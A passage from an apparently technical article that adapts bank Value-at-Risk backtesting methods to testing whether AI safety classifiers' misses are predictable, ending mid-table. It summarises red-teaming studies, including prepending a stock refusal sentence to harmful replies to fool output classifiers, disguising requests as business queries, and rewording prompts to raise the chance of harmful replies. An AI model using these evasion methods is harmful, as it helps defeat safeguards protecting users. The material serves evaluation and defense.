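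The same record shows why the cut-off of 3.84 can mislead. Suppose the developer had promised a miss rate of 1%. With no misses, Kupiec's formula includes zero multiplied by the logarithm of zero. Campbell therefore calls the statistic undefined, but the usual convention is to drop that term, which leaves −2 × 300 × ln 0.99 = 6.03. According to the chi-squared distribution, a statistic this large should occur only 1.4% of the time when the promise is accurate. The true figure is 5.3%, with 4.9% from no misses and 0.4% from nine or more. The tester would therefore reject the promise for too few misses when using the approximation, but not when using an exact calculation at the 5% level.

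Other tests' rejection rates can be much further from the intended rate. In *Evaluating Value-at-Risk Models with Desk-Level Data*, Berkowitz, Christoffersen and Pelletier (2009) simulated accurate 1% forecasts over 250 days and applied cut-offs that should have rejected 10% of them. Their discrete duration test rejected 53% and the Markov test rejected 5%.

The remedy is to simulate the distribution instead of assuming it. Berkowitz and colleagues proceed in these steps:

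1. Generate 9,999 records of the same length as the real one, with independent misses at the promised rate.
2. Calculate the test statistic for each.
3. Count how many are at least as large as the real record's statistic, add one, and divide by 10,000. The result is the p-value.

With few misses, many simulated records have the same test statistic as the real one, so the procedure breaks ties at random. Pajhede also recommends simulated p-values for his tests. Simulated p-values avoid a problem in his paper, where the theorem and its proof give different degrees of freedom for the Markov duration test.

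If the developer promised no rate, or the tester cares only about clustering, the tester can instead use a permutation test, which shuffles the real record many times and keeps the number of misses fixed. In the main example, shuffling would produce eight or more adjacent pairs less than once in a billion tries, so the conclusion does not depend on the chi-squared approximation. The one-in-ten chance given earlier for two adjacent misses among 20 cases was also a permutation p-value.

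Simulation corrects the p-values, but with few misses a test still has low power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real fault. Campbell reports Kupiec's calculation for a bank whose 1% VaR is actually breached on 3% of days. A year of data gives a 65% chance of detecting this, and two years about 90%. Clustering is harder to detect. Pajhede simulated a forecast whose breach rate rose from 1% to 3% for five days after each breach, and with 1,000 days of data each of his tests detected it less than half the time.

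Danielsson recommends having at least ten breaches, which take about four years to accumulate for a 1% VaR. A safeguard with a true miss rate of 0.1% would need about 10,000 labelled harmful cases to produce ten misses. It is therefore harder to show that a better safeguard's failures are unpredictable, because it produces fewer misses to test.

Campbell reviews tests that may get more from a small record by checking a bank's forecasts at several levels, such as 1%, 5% and 10%, because milder breaches are more common. The gains in his simulations were modest, with detection rising from 25.5% to 33.3% for one poor forecasting model and from 11.8% to 14.8% for another. A tester with access to a classifier's scores could similarly check whether harmful cases that the classifier only just caught cluster together. This would help only if near misses and real misses have the same causes.

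### The Basel traffic lights

Bank supervisors deal with the low power of these tests by using three zones instead of a single cut-off. The Basel Committee counts breaches of the 1% VaR over 250 days and sets a multiplier for the bank's capital requirement accordingly. The last three columns below follow from the Committee's table of probabilities, which assumes independent days:

| Zone | Breaches | Multiplier | If the true rate is 1% | If it is 2% | If it is 3% |
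|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70–1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

A bank whose losses exceed its VaR twice as often as they should still has a 44% chance of being placed in the green zone. If supervisors allowed fewer misses in that zone to catch more such banks, they would also penalise more banks with accurate models. The amber zone is a compromise. The Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), the original version of the rules, puts the burden of proof in the amber zone on the bank, whose capital requirement should generally go up unless it can show that its model is sound.

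The same table would apply to a safeguard with a promised miss rate of 1%, tested on 250 independent harmful cases. If its true miss rate were 3%, it would still have about a one in eight chance of being rated green.

The zones don't depend on when breaches happen, and clustering makes the probabilities in the table wrong. If breaches always came in pairs, a bank with exactly the right average would land in the red zone about 0.9% of the time instead of 0.03%, because its yearly count would vary more.

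The 1996 framework partly acknowledges this problem. It notes that a sudden market change could cause many breaches in a short time, all for the same reason, and that supervisors might respond differently than they would to ten separate incidents. But it allows a different response only in "the most extraordinary circumstances".

Individual trading desks face a looser limit. Under the current rules, a desk loses the right to use the bank's own model if it has more than 12 breaches of its 1% VaR in a year, or more than 30 of its 2.5% VaR. An accurate model would average about 2.5 and 6.

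### Results from banks and markets

Berkowitz and colleagues studied daily profits, losses and 1% VaR forecasts for four trading desks at a large international bank from 2001 to 2004. The bank used historical simulation, which bases today's VaR on the losses of recent days, weighted equally. This method gets the average number of breaches about right but reacts slowly when volatility rises, so breaches tend to cluster.

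They first used the data to compare the tests. They fitted a model of changing volatility to each desk, generated artificial profits and losses from it, and forecast these with historical simulation over a 250-day window. Every such forecast is faulty by design, so a good test should reject often. These are the rejection rates for a 1% VaR with 1,000 days of data, at the 10% significance level and with simulated p-values:

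| Test | Desk 1 | Desk 2 | Desk 3 | Desk 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on past breaches and the forecast | 62% | 53% | 53% | 57% |
| Correlation with the last five outcomes | 52% | 36% | 15% | 42% |
| Gaps between breaches, discrete | 34% | 42% | 4% | 50% |
| Gaps between breaches, Weibull | 18% | 22% | 5% | 27% |
| Markov, joint | 17% | 17% | 4% | 20% |
| Kupiec | 3% | 7% | 1% | 9% |

The regression, a version of Engle and Manganelli's test, did best for every desk. It also uses the VaR forecast, while the other tests use only the hit sequence. Kupiec's test is set to reject 10% of accurate forecasts, and it rejected these faulty ones even less often, because historical simulation keeps the number of breaches close to the target. A developer who adjusted a safeguard's threshold every month to hold the average miss rate steady would probably pass a test that only counts misses, for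 the same reason.

The ranking of the tests depends on the number of breaches. For a 5% VaR, which produces five times as many, the discrete duration test overtook the regression on desks 2 and 4 in the longer samples. With 1,000 days, the duration test rejected 84% of the faulty forecasts for desk 4, compared with 73% for the regression.

The ranking may also not hold for safeguards. Market volatility rises and falls over weeks, so breaches cluster loosely. An attacker who repeats a successful prompt might produce several misses in a row, which the Markov test is well suited to detect.

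Berkowitz and colleagues then applied 11 tests to the bank's actual forecasts:

| Desk | Days | Breaches | Expected | Tests that rejected at the 10% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 873 | 9 | 9 | None |
| 2 | 811 | 5 | 8 | One, which uses the forecasts of all four desks |
| 3 | 623 | 1 | 6 | Most, including Kupiec's |
| 4 | 623 | 4 | 6 | Two, both of which look beyond the previous day |

They conclude that the forecasts for three of the four desks were inaccurate, two of them because of clustering. The evidence against desk 3's forecasts is convincing, but the problem there was too few breaches, which a safeguard's developer would hardly mind. The evidence of clustering is much weaker, because three of the 33 tests on the other desks were significant at the 10% level, about as many as would be expected by chance.

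For Desk 4, the Markov test was not significant (p = 0.37), but the test of correlation with the last five outcomes gave a p-value of 0.009. A single pair of breaches a few days apart would produce a correlation statistic of about the size observed. If four breaches fall at random among 623 days, at least two will be within five days of each other about 9% of the time. The reported p-value is lower because the simulated records had six breaches on average, and one close pair affects the statistic less when there are more breaches. The desk's forecasts may well have been slow to react, but four breaches are too few to tell.

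Longer records give clearer results. Danielsson applied the rate and independence tests to several methods of forecasting the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, using market data rather than a bank's own records. From 1998 to 2006, historical simulation passed both tests easily, with statistics of 0.05 for the rate and 1.52 for independence. When he extended the period to 2009 to include the financial crisis, historical simulation failed both, with statistics of 24.9 and 4.11. GARCH, a method that models changing volatility directly, also failed the rate test over the longer period (16.9) but passed the independence test (0.00).

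## Testing whether features of the prompt predict a miss

The regression that did best in the comparison by Berkowitz and colleagues used only past breaches and the bank's own forecast, but the method works with anything the tester knew before the outcome. For a safeguard, that could be the prompt's language, length or topic.

The main example below is an invented safeguard with a promised miss rate of 2%. Testers sent it 10,000 attacks, with these results:

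| Language of the prompt | Attacks | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9,000 | 120 | 1.33% |
| Any other | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |

The overall rate is exactly what the developer promised, so Kupiec's statistic is zero.

### The dynamic quantile test

Engle and Manganelli begin by subtracting the promised rate p from each outcome. With a promise of 2%, a miss counts as 0.98 and a catch as −0.02. If misses occur at the promised rate whatever the information set says, these adjusted outcomes average zero in every group that a tester could have picked out beforehand. No variable known in advance should then help to predict them. Their dynamic quantile test checks this as follows:

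1. Calculate the adjusted outcome h for each case.
2. Choose the variables to test, and add a constant, which equals 1 for every case and picks up an overall rate that is too high or too low.
3. Fit the regression h = δ0 + δ1x1 + … + δkxk + error by least squares.
4. Test whether all the coefficients, including δ0, are zero.

If X is the table of variables, with one row for each case, the test statistic is

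```
DQ = δ′X′Xδ / (p × (1 − p))
```

The numerator is the sum of the squared fitted values. If the promise is accurate, p(1 − p) is the variance of one outcome, and in a long record the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per coefficient.

The example has one variable, which is 1 for prompts in other languages and 0 for English. The fitted value for each group is the gap between its miss rate and 2%, which is −0.00667 for English and 0.06 for other languages:

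```
numerator = 9,000 × 0.00667² + 1,000 × 0.06² = 0.4 + 3.6 = 4.0
DQ        = 4.0 / (0.02 × 0.98) = 204
```

With two coefficients the 5% cut-off is 5.99, so the safeguard fails by a huge margin.

Engle and Manganelli suggest including several past outcomes, the VaR forecast, an indicator for each calendar year and any measure of volatility that the tester thinks might be informative. Someone testing a safeguard can choose predictors with similar freedom, but the classifier's own score doesn't belong in the regression, because the score and the threshold together determine the outcome.

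### A version for yes-or-no outcomes

A straight line is an awkward model of an outcome that can only be 0 or 1. If the miss rate is 1% for prompts of 100 words and 5% for prompts of 500 words, the line through those points predicts a 150% chance of a miss at 15,000 words. Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Pham (2012), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk: From Dynamic Quantile to Dynamic Binary Tests*, also object that the size of the errors around the line depends on the coefficients that the tester is trying to estimate. They replace the line with a curve that stays between 0 and 1:

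```
P(miss) = F(c + δ1x1 + … + δkxk)
```

In a logit model, F(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A probit model uses the cumulative normal distribution instead, usually with similar results. If the promise is accurate for every kind of prompt, all the δs are zero and F(c) equals p. The test compares the likelihood of the fitted model with that of the promised rate, as Kupiec's test does. With only two groups, the logit model reproduces both miss rates exactly:

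```
fitted:    120 ln(0.0133) + 8,880 ln(0.9867) + 80 ln(0.08) + 920 ln(0.92) = −916.1
promised:  200 ln(0.02) + 9,800 ln(0.98)                                 = −980.4
statistic = 2 × (980.4 − 916.1) ≈ 129
```

The cut-off is again 5.99, or 3.84 if the tester leaves the overall rate free and tests only for language. The statistic is 129 in both cases because the overall rate is exact. It differs from the linear test's 204 because the two statistics are close only when the promise is nearly accurate.

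Dumitrescu and colleagues use a dynamic model, in which the chance of a breach can also depend on the previous day's chance and outcome. They tried seven versions in simulations. With a 5% VaR and a short record, all the tests they compared, old and new, rejected accurate forecasts too often. After they corrected the cut-offs by simulation, a version that included the previous day's VaR detected faulty forecasts most often, though they describe the power of most of the tests as low.

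A logit model also breaks down when a feature completely separates the misses from the catches, as it would in the first section's record of 20 cases if the two misses were the only prompts in Welsh. The best-fitting coefficient for Welsh is then infinite. The likelihood still has a limit, which gives a likelihood-ratio statistic of 13.0. Under the chi-squared distribution, a value that large has a 0.03% probability of occurring by chance, but the exact probability is one in 190, or 0.5%, as before. A permutation test is therefore safer here too.

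All these calculations assume the cases are independent. If the 10,000 attacks were 500 attacks in 20 near-identical copies each, and all the copies of an attack succeeded or failed together, the evidence would be 4 misses in 50 attacks against 6 in 450. The statistic would then fall from 129 to 6.4, which still passes the cut-off of 3.84, but the evidence would no longer be overwhelming.

### Predicting new cases

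A large test statistic shows that a pattern exists, but the pattern may still be too weak to be much use for prediction. To check, a tester can fit the model on some of the cases, use it to forecast the others, and compare the result with a constant forecast equal to the average miss rate in the cases used for fitting. If the constant were the promised rate instead, the model could beat it just by getting the overall miss rate right.

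In the example, a constant forecast of 2% has an average squared error of 0.0196. If the same miss rates hold in the new cases, forecasting 1.33% for attacks in English and 8% for attacks in other languages lowers the error only to 0.0192. Knowing the language of a single attack does little to help predict whether the safeguard will miss it, because the safeguard still catches 92% of the attacks in other languages. Language is much more useful for choosing which prompts to check again. A developer who gave every non-English prompt a second check would examine 10% of the attacks, and these would include 40% of the misses.

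Testers often summarise this kind of ranking with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen miss gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen catch, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5, a perfect ranking scores 1, and ranking by language alone scores 0.65.

Rewrites of the same prompt need to be all in the training set or all in the test set, or the model may succeed by recognising copies. Holding out a whole dataset or the most recent month of data is a harder test, and closer to what a developer needs, because next month's attacks will come from new sources.

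A tester who tries 20 irrelevant features at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result, if the tests are independent. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) made 45 pairwise comparisons among ten safety classifiers, and so required a p-value below 0.05/45, or 0.0011. For 20 yes-or-no features, the correction raises the chi-squared cut-off from 3.84 to 9.1. Even for a million features the cut-off would be only about 30, so the language pattern in the example would remain significant after almost any number of tests.

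The Bonferroni correction is too strict when features overlap, as "not in English" and "contains no Latin letters" do. The tester can instead shuffle the misses among the cases many times, note the largest statistic across all features each time, and see how often it is at least as large as the largest one in the real data. Either method works only if the tester also counts the features they tried and dropped.

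Once a pattern has held up on new cases, the developer can give each group of prompts its own threshold, and possibly its own guarantee.

### Predicting the errors of three classifiers

Companies often promise customers that no employee will read their prompts, so nobody can label the classifier's decisions as right or wrong. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, therefore tried to predict a classifier's errors using labelled data from elsewhere. They ran three openly available classifiers on up to 6,000 prompts from each of 13 public datasets and recorded whether each decision was right. The datasets covered harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract hidden information, and harmless prompts.

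A second model, the correctness model, then received a prompt and the classifier's verdict, and predicted whether the verdict was right. Faulkner and colleagues held out each dataset in turn, so the correctness model never learned from the dataset on which they tested it. They tried three kinds:

- GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, with instructions and ten labelled examples.
- A small neural network that reads an embedding, a list of numbers summarising the text. In one variant, a scrambled fingerprint replaced the embedding to protect privacy.
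- Language models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned for the task.

They compared each one with a baseline that calls every decision correct. The baseline's accuracy is the classifier's own accuracy, so any gain over it comes from spotting errors. The last three columns give the gain of the best model of each kind in percentage points, averaged over the 13 datasets:

| Classifier | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Baseline accuracy | GPT-5.4 | Small network | Fine-tuned model |
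|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 59% | 10% | 58% | 25.8 | 14.4 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 46% | 7% | 68% | 11.2 | 3.0 | 8.2 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard (OpenAI) | 49% | 6% | 69% | 13.6 | 3.1 | 6.8 |

The results differ greatly between datasets, which the averages don't show. Using GPT-5.4 improved Granite Guardian's accuracy on 10 or 11 of the 13 datasets, depending on how the researchers chose the instructions and examples. It improved GPT-OSS-Safeguard's accuracy on 9 or 10, and Qwen3Guard's on only 6 to 8. The small networks and fine-tuned models improved accuracy on 5 to 9 datasets.

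Even the best method brought no gain for Granite Guardian on two datasets, OpenOrca and LLMail. OpenOrca contains only harmless prompts, so it has no harmful prompts to miss, and a baseline that trusts every decision is hard to beat if false alarms are rare. The lack of gain on LLMail is more worrying because that dataset comes from a contest in which people adapted their prompt injections to the defenses, as determined attackers do.

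These gains don't show whether misses are predictable. Accuracy counts both misses and false alarms as errors, although most of the errors were probably misses, given the rates in the table. The bigger problem is that the gains are measured against a baseline that always predicts "correct". Granite Guardian missed 59% of harmful prompts, so on those prompts that baseline would be right about 41% of the time. Always predicting "wrong" would be right 59% of the time, a gain of 18 points without using any information about individual prompts. To show that misses are predictable, a forecaster has to beat one that gives every harmful prompt the same miss rate.

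A test of whether features of the prompt predict a miss would also have to hide the classifier's verdict from the correctness model. Among harmful prompts, every "harmless" verdict is a miss, so a correctness model that sees the verdict can identify every miss from it alone. In CorrectGuard, the correctness model isn't told which prompts are harmful, and calling a "harmless" verdict wrong amounts to classifying the prompt as harmful. GPT-5.4 is therefore classifying the prompt a second time, and unsurprisingly, a large, recent model often improves on a classifier with two billion parameters. The improvement is useful to a developer, but it doesn't show that the misses follow a simple pattern. The small network is closer to a simple model, and it gained only about three points on the two better classifiers.

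Faulkner and colleagues also examined the probabilities given by all the correctness models except GPT-5.4, which gave only yes-or-no answers. On unfamiliar datasets, the average gap between the predicted chance of being correct and the actual share correct was at least 0.2 for every model. A developer who averaged these probabilities to estimate a classifier's accuracy could easily be off by 20 percentage points. The probabilities were better at ranking answers by how likely they were to be correct, with AUROCs of up to 0.78, although the lowest was only 0.55.

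A developer could use the ranking alone to decide which verdicts to trust, accepting the highest-ranked decisions and sending the rest for another check. With the best correctness model for each classifier, they could accept 37.5–52.0% of decisions with 15% of those wrong, or 23.8–36.1% with 10% wrong. Accepting every decision would leave 33–44% wrong. But the researchers found these cut-offs using the test labels, which a developer in this situation doesn't have. Because the probabilities are so poorly calibrated, a cut-off chosen on other data could leave far more than 15% of the accepted decisions wrong.

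### Refusal phrases

A single sentence of refusal in a chatbot's reply can be enough to predict a miss. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) began by examining the training data of classifiers that read the chatbot's reply. One widely used dataset, WildGuardMix, has 21,286 replies to harmful prompts. Half of them are refusals, and every refusal is labelled "unharmful". In a second dataset, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful. A classifier trained on such data could learn that any reply containing a refusal is safe, even if harmful instructions follow.

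To test this, the researchers took 282 harmful replies and added a refusal at the beginning, such as "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request", without changing anything else. They tried three refusals and three control sentences, including "The capital of France is Paris." These are the shares of harmful replies for which at least one of the three sentences turned a catch into a miss:

| Classifier | Training data | Refusals | Controls |
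|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Aegis2 includes 5,200 added safe replies of many kinds, some of which change the subject or explain the danger, so a stock refusal is a weaker clue to the label. Refusals affected the two classifiers trained on this data barely more than the control sentences did. The study's four other classifiers, whose training data is undisclosed, were also vulnerable to varying degrees. Smaller versions of a classifier generally did worse than larger ones.

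The percentages in the table are shares of all the harmful replies, including those the classifier missed even without an added sentence. For WildGuard, those were 33%. One refusal alone accounted for the full 37.7%, which would bring the miss rate to about 70%, unless it also turned some misses into catches. More complete refusals flipped more verdicts. "I cannot" flipped 4.6%, and "I cannot fulfill your request" flipped 21.4%.

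This experiment gives stronger evidence than a regression on past traffic would, because the researchers changed only one thing. It also shows that a developer could have suspected the weakness before testing the classifier, by counting labels in the training data. The experiment doesn't measure how often harmful replies in real use contain a refusal. If they rarely do, the feature would explain few of the misses in a record of ordinary traffic, and a regression might not detect it until an attacker began to exploit it.

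Knowing the cause allowed Feng and colleagues to repair seven classifiers. They identified the components that responded to refusals and switched them off, which in most cases meant less than 5% of the components they examined. The average share of flipped verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, with little change in accuracy on ordinary replies.

### Unfamiliar prompts

Classifiers may also be more likely to miss prompts that don't resemble published ones. Young tested his ten classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 he wrote for the study, many of them disguised as business or research requests. Qwen3Guard judged 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The smallest drop was 6.5 points, for a version of Granite Guardian that was much less accurate than Qwen3Guard on the public prompts. Young suggests that some classifiers may have been trained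 on the public prompts.

However, 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, and this distorts the comparison for any classifier that rarely blocks anything. The published totals make it possible to work out roughly how each classifier did on the harmful prompts alone. (The ranges allow for every possible result on the ten harmless prompts in the new set.)

| Classifier | Reported drop in accuracy | Harmful public prompts blocked | Harmful new prompts blocked |
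|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 57.2 points | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard 3 8B | 26.2 points | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 6.5 points | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard did perform much worse on the new prompts. Meta's LlamaGuard 3 blocked about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its apparent drop comes almost entirely from a difference in the mix of harmless and harmful prompts. Novelty predicts misses for Qwen3Guard but not for the other two classifiers.

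Even for Qwen3Guard, the cause is uncertain. The new prompts were unfamiliar, but they were also better disguised than most of the public ones, and Young wrote them in styles he expected to work. Across all classifiers, 87% of verdicts on attacks with a business framing were misses, compared with 8–24% for the categories of JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of mostly blunt requests. There were only 28 business prompts, all in English and by the same author. A better test would disguise old and new requests in the same way.

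Another classifier's mistakes may also help predict a miss. At least seven of the ten classifiers misjudged each of 291 prompts, mostly role-play jailbreaks and requests framed as research. If the classifiers had erred independently on harmful prompts, at the rates Young reports, at least seven would have misjudged only about 140 prompts. Someone with no access to a particular safeguard could therefore learn something about its weak points by attacking free ones.

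### The chance that a refusal fails

A chatbot's replies to the same prompt vary, so each prompt has its own chance of getting a harmful reply. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. A tester can estimate it directly by sending the prompt many times and counting the harmful replies.

The chance of a harmful reply is often small but rarely zero. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five openly available models without jailbreaks. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely reply, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, it answered 74.0% harmfully at least once. For the most resistant model, Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A test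 that sends each prompt once will record nearly all these requests as catches.

Sending every prompt 10,000 times is expensive. Angell and colleagues save effort by altering the model's internal activity so that it complies more often, and sampling replies from this unsafe version. Each harmful reply then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

```
weight = P(reply | original model) / P(reply | unsafe version)
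```

The average weight, with harmless replies counted as zero, estimates the original model's chance of a harmful reply. An auditor makes the same correction after reading more of the suspicious traffic. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition, but it requires access to the model's internals.

The estimated chance of a harmful reply also depends heavily on the exact wording of the request. The researchers had another model reword each request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Llama 3.1's estimated chance of a harmful reply was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. The two versions have the same topic, language and intent, so a regression on those features would give them the same forecast.

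### Forecasting the riskiest prompts

Even a well-measured test set is tiny compared with real use. OpenAI has a method that simulates deployment to estimate how common a behavior will be, but it becomes imprecise for very rare behaviors, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out. Jones and colleagues instead extrapolate from the prompts that came closest to failing. The steps are:

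1. Measure the elicitation probability q of each of m test prompts.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q), which rises with q.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts with a higher score.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected in deployment, and convert the score there back to a probability.

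The fourth step gives the risk that one prompt in n should exceed. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums such as record floods. For many distributions, the highest values approximately follow such a line.

On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the risk by the same factor. In this invented example, the exponent shrinks by a quarter each time:

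| Riskiest prompt in | Chance of a harmful reply | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−4 = 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10^−3 = 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10^−2.25 = 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^−1.69 = 2.1% | Forecast |

Many small risks can add up, so Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply across all the prompts. If 100,000 prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful reply, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

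The researchers generated up to 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances to test the forecasts. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and the versions of those models from before safety training. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

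A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

Most of these experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole replies and searched them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude and were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest prompt would have more than a 50% chance of success. All the tests assume that deployment prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that nobody adapts to the model.

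Later tests have had mixed results. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the highest risk in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But this was much easier than forecasting for a deployment a hundred times the size of the test, because the second group was only a little over twice as large as the first, and rewordings of the same request could fall in both.

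Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real chatbot prompts marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Starting a reply with an offensive word is a much milder failure than explaining how to make a weapon, but the result shows that the method can underestimate risk even when the test and deployment prompts come from the same collection.

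They trace the errors to three sources. First, chance variation in the highest test scores affects every model and usually raises the forecast, which fits Jones and colleagues' finding that overestimates were more common. Second, the true relationship may curve away from the straight line, in either direction. Third, deployment may include a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks, which can only make the forecast too low. In one of their experiments, highly optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the ordinary prompts carry no information about the rare ones, no method of fitting the line can correct this error.

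Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model itself so that its riskiest prompts fall closer to the line. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks far less likely. A version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast in 33 of 40 test sets.

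## Testing whether the miss rate changes over time

The date of a prompt can help predict a miss, just as its language can. The miss rate may creep up as attackers move on to methods the safeguard has never seen, jump when one new attack spreads, or jump when the developer updates the safeguard or the chatbot. These are the monthly misses of three invented safeguards, each with a promised miss rate of 2% and 1,000 harmful cases a month:

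| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow decay | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| New attack | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 80 | 24 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Faulty update | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |

Each safeguard missed 200 of 10,000 cases, the promised rate. Each received an update at the start of month 7, but only the third safeguard's update did any harm.

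The dynamic quantile test can look for all three patterns if the tester changes the variables. The month number picks up a trend. A variable that is 0 before the update and 1 after it picks up a jump on that date, and a separate indicator for each month picks up any unusual month. With the overall rate left free, the statistics are:

| Variable | 5% cut-off | Slow decay | New attack | Faulty update |
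|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month number | 3.84 | 16.8 | 0.5 | 55.7 |
| Before or after the update | 3.84 | 12.2 | 21.8 | 76.5 |
| Each month separately | 16.9 | 16.8 | 210.6 | 76.5 |

The trend test easily detects the slow decay but doesn't detect the new attack. Testing the months separately gives the slow decay the same statistic as before, 16.8, but the cut-off rises to 16.9 because there are now nine differences to test, so the safeguard just passes. The before-and-after test is the easiest to misread. It rejects a constant miss rate for the second safeguard because a burst of misses came and went before the update, and a careless tester would conclude that the update had halved the miss rate.

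If nobody knows when a jump happened, the tester can try every date and keep the largest statistic. The tester then has to set the cut-off by shuffling the records, as in a search over many features.

### Slow decay

Evidence of decay is scarce because most collections of attacks have no usable dates. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that a single snapshot cannot show drift, however the tester splits it.

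In the best-known exception, *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, and about 900 of the jailbreaks came from forums and other sites, with their real dates. The researchers simulated the other 3,000 using 76 jailbreak templates from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which ones worked. For each day, they drew ten templates, favoring those that had many votes or were gaining them quickly, and inserted a different harmful request into each.

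A detector trained on the first month of data and then left unchanged became less accurate, with its miss rate rising from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Across the whole period, with the false alarm rate fixed at 0.1%, it missed about 4% of jailbreaks. A second detector was retrained every week, using its own classifications of the new prompts as labels, and missed only 0.3%. Retraining on the true labels instead did not reduce the miss rate further.

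Retraining the detector on its own classifications works only while it still recognises most new attacks. When the researchers started with one week of labelled data and retrained the detector monthly, it missed 4.4% of jailbreaks at a false alarm rate of 0.3%, compared with 4.5% without retraining. They also tested two kinds of machine-generated attack that were absent from the dataset. The retrained detector caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other, counting only attacks that drew a harmful reply.

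We can be less certain that the decay was slow. The dataset has about 360 jailbreaks in an average 28-day period, so a miss rate of 5.5% is about 20 misses, and one or two popular templates could account for all of them. Piet and colleagues averaged their results over 28 days, which would make a sudden jump look gradual. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. The attacks are now three years old, so the figures are better evidence that an unchanged detector can decay than of how fast one would decay today.

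### New attacks

More recent evidence comes from Sangfor, a Chinese security company that sells a small safety classifier for screening prompts and replies. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier went live on 30 March 2026, and that by June the company had found 15 new kinds of threat the classifier needed to learn. Some were disguises for familiar requests, such as rewriting them in classical Chinese. Others were ordinary-looking requests on topics the training data had not covered, such as help with gambling.

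For each threat, Sangfor's staff confirmed the problem, and an automated system then wrote about 4,000 training examples and retrained the classifier. The process took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. It worked for all but one of the 15 threats, an attack in a language with little training data.

The paper follows six of the threats through six successive updates. The scores below are F1 scores, which count both misses and false alarms and reach 100 for a perfect classifier:

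| Threat | Original version | Just before its own update | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
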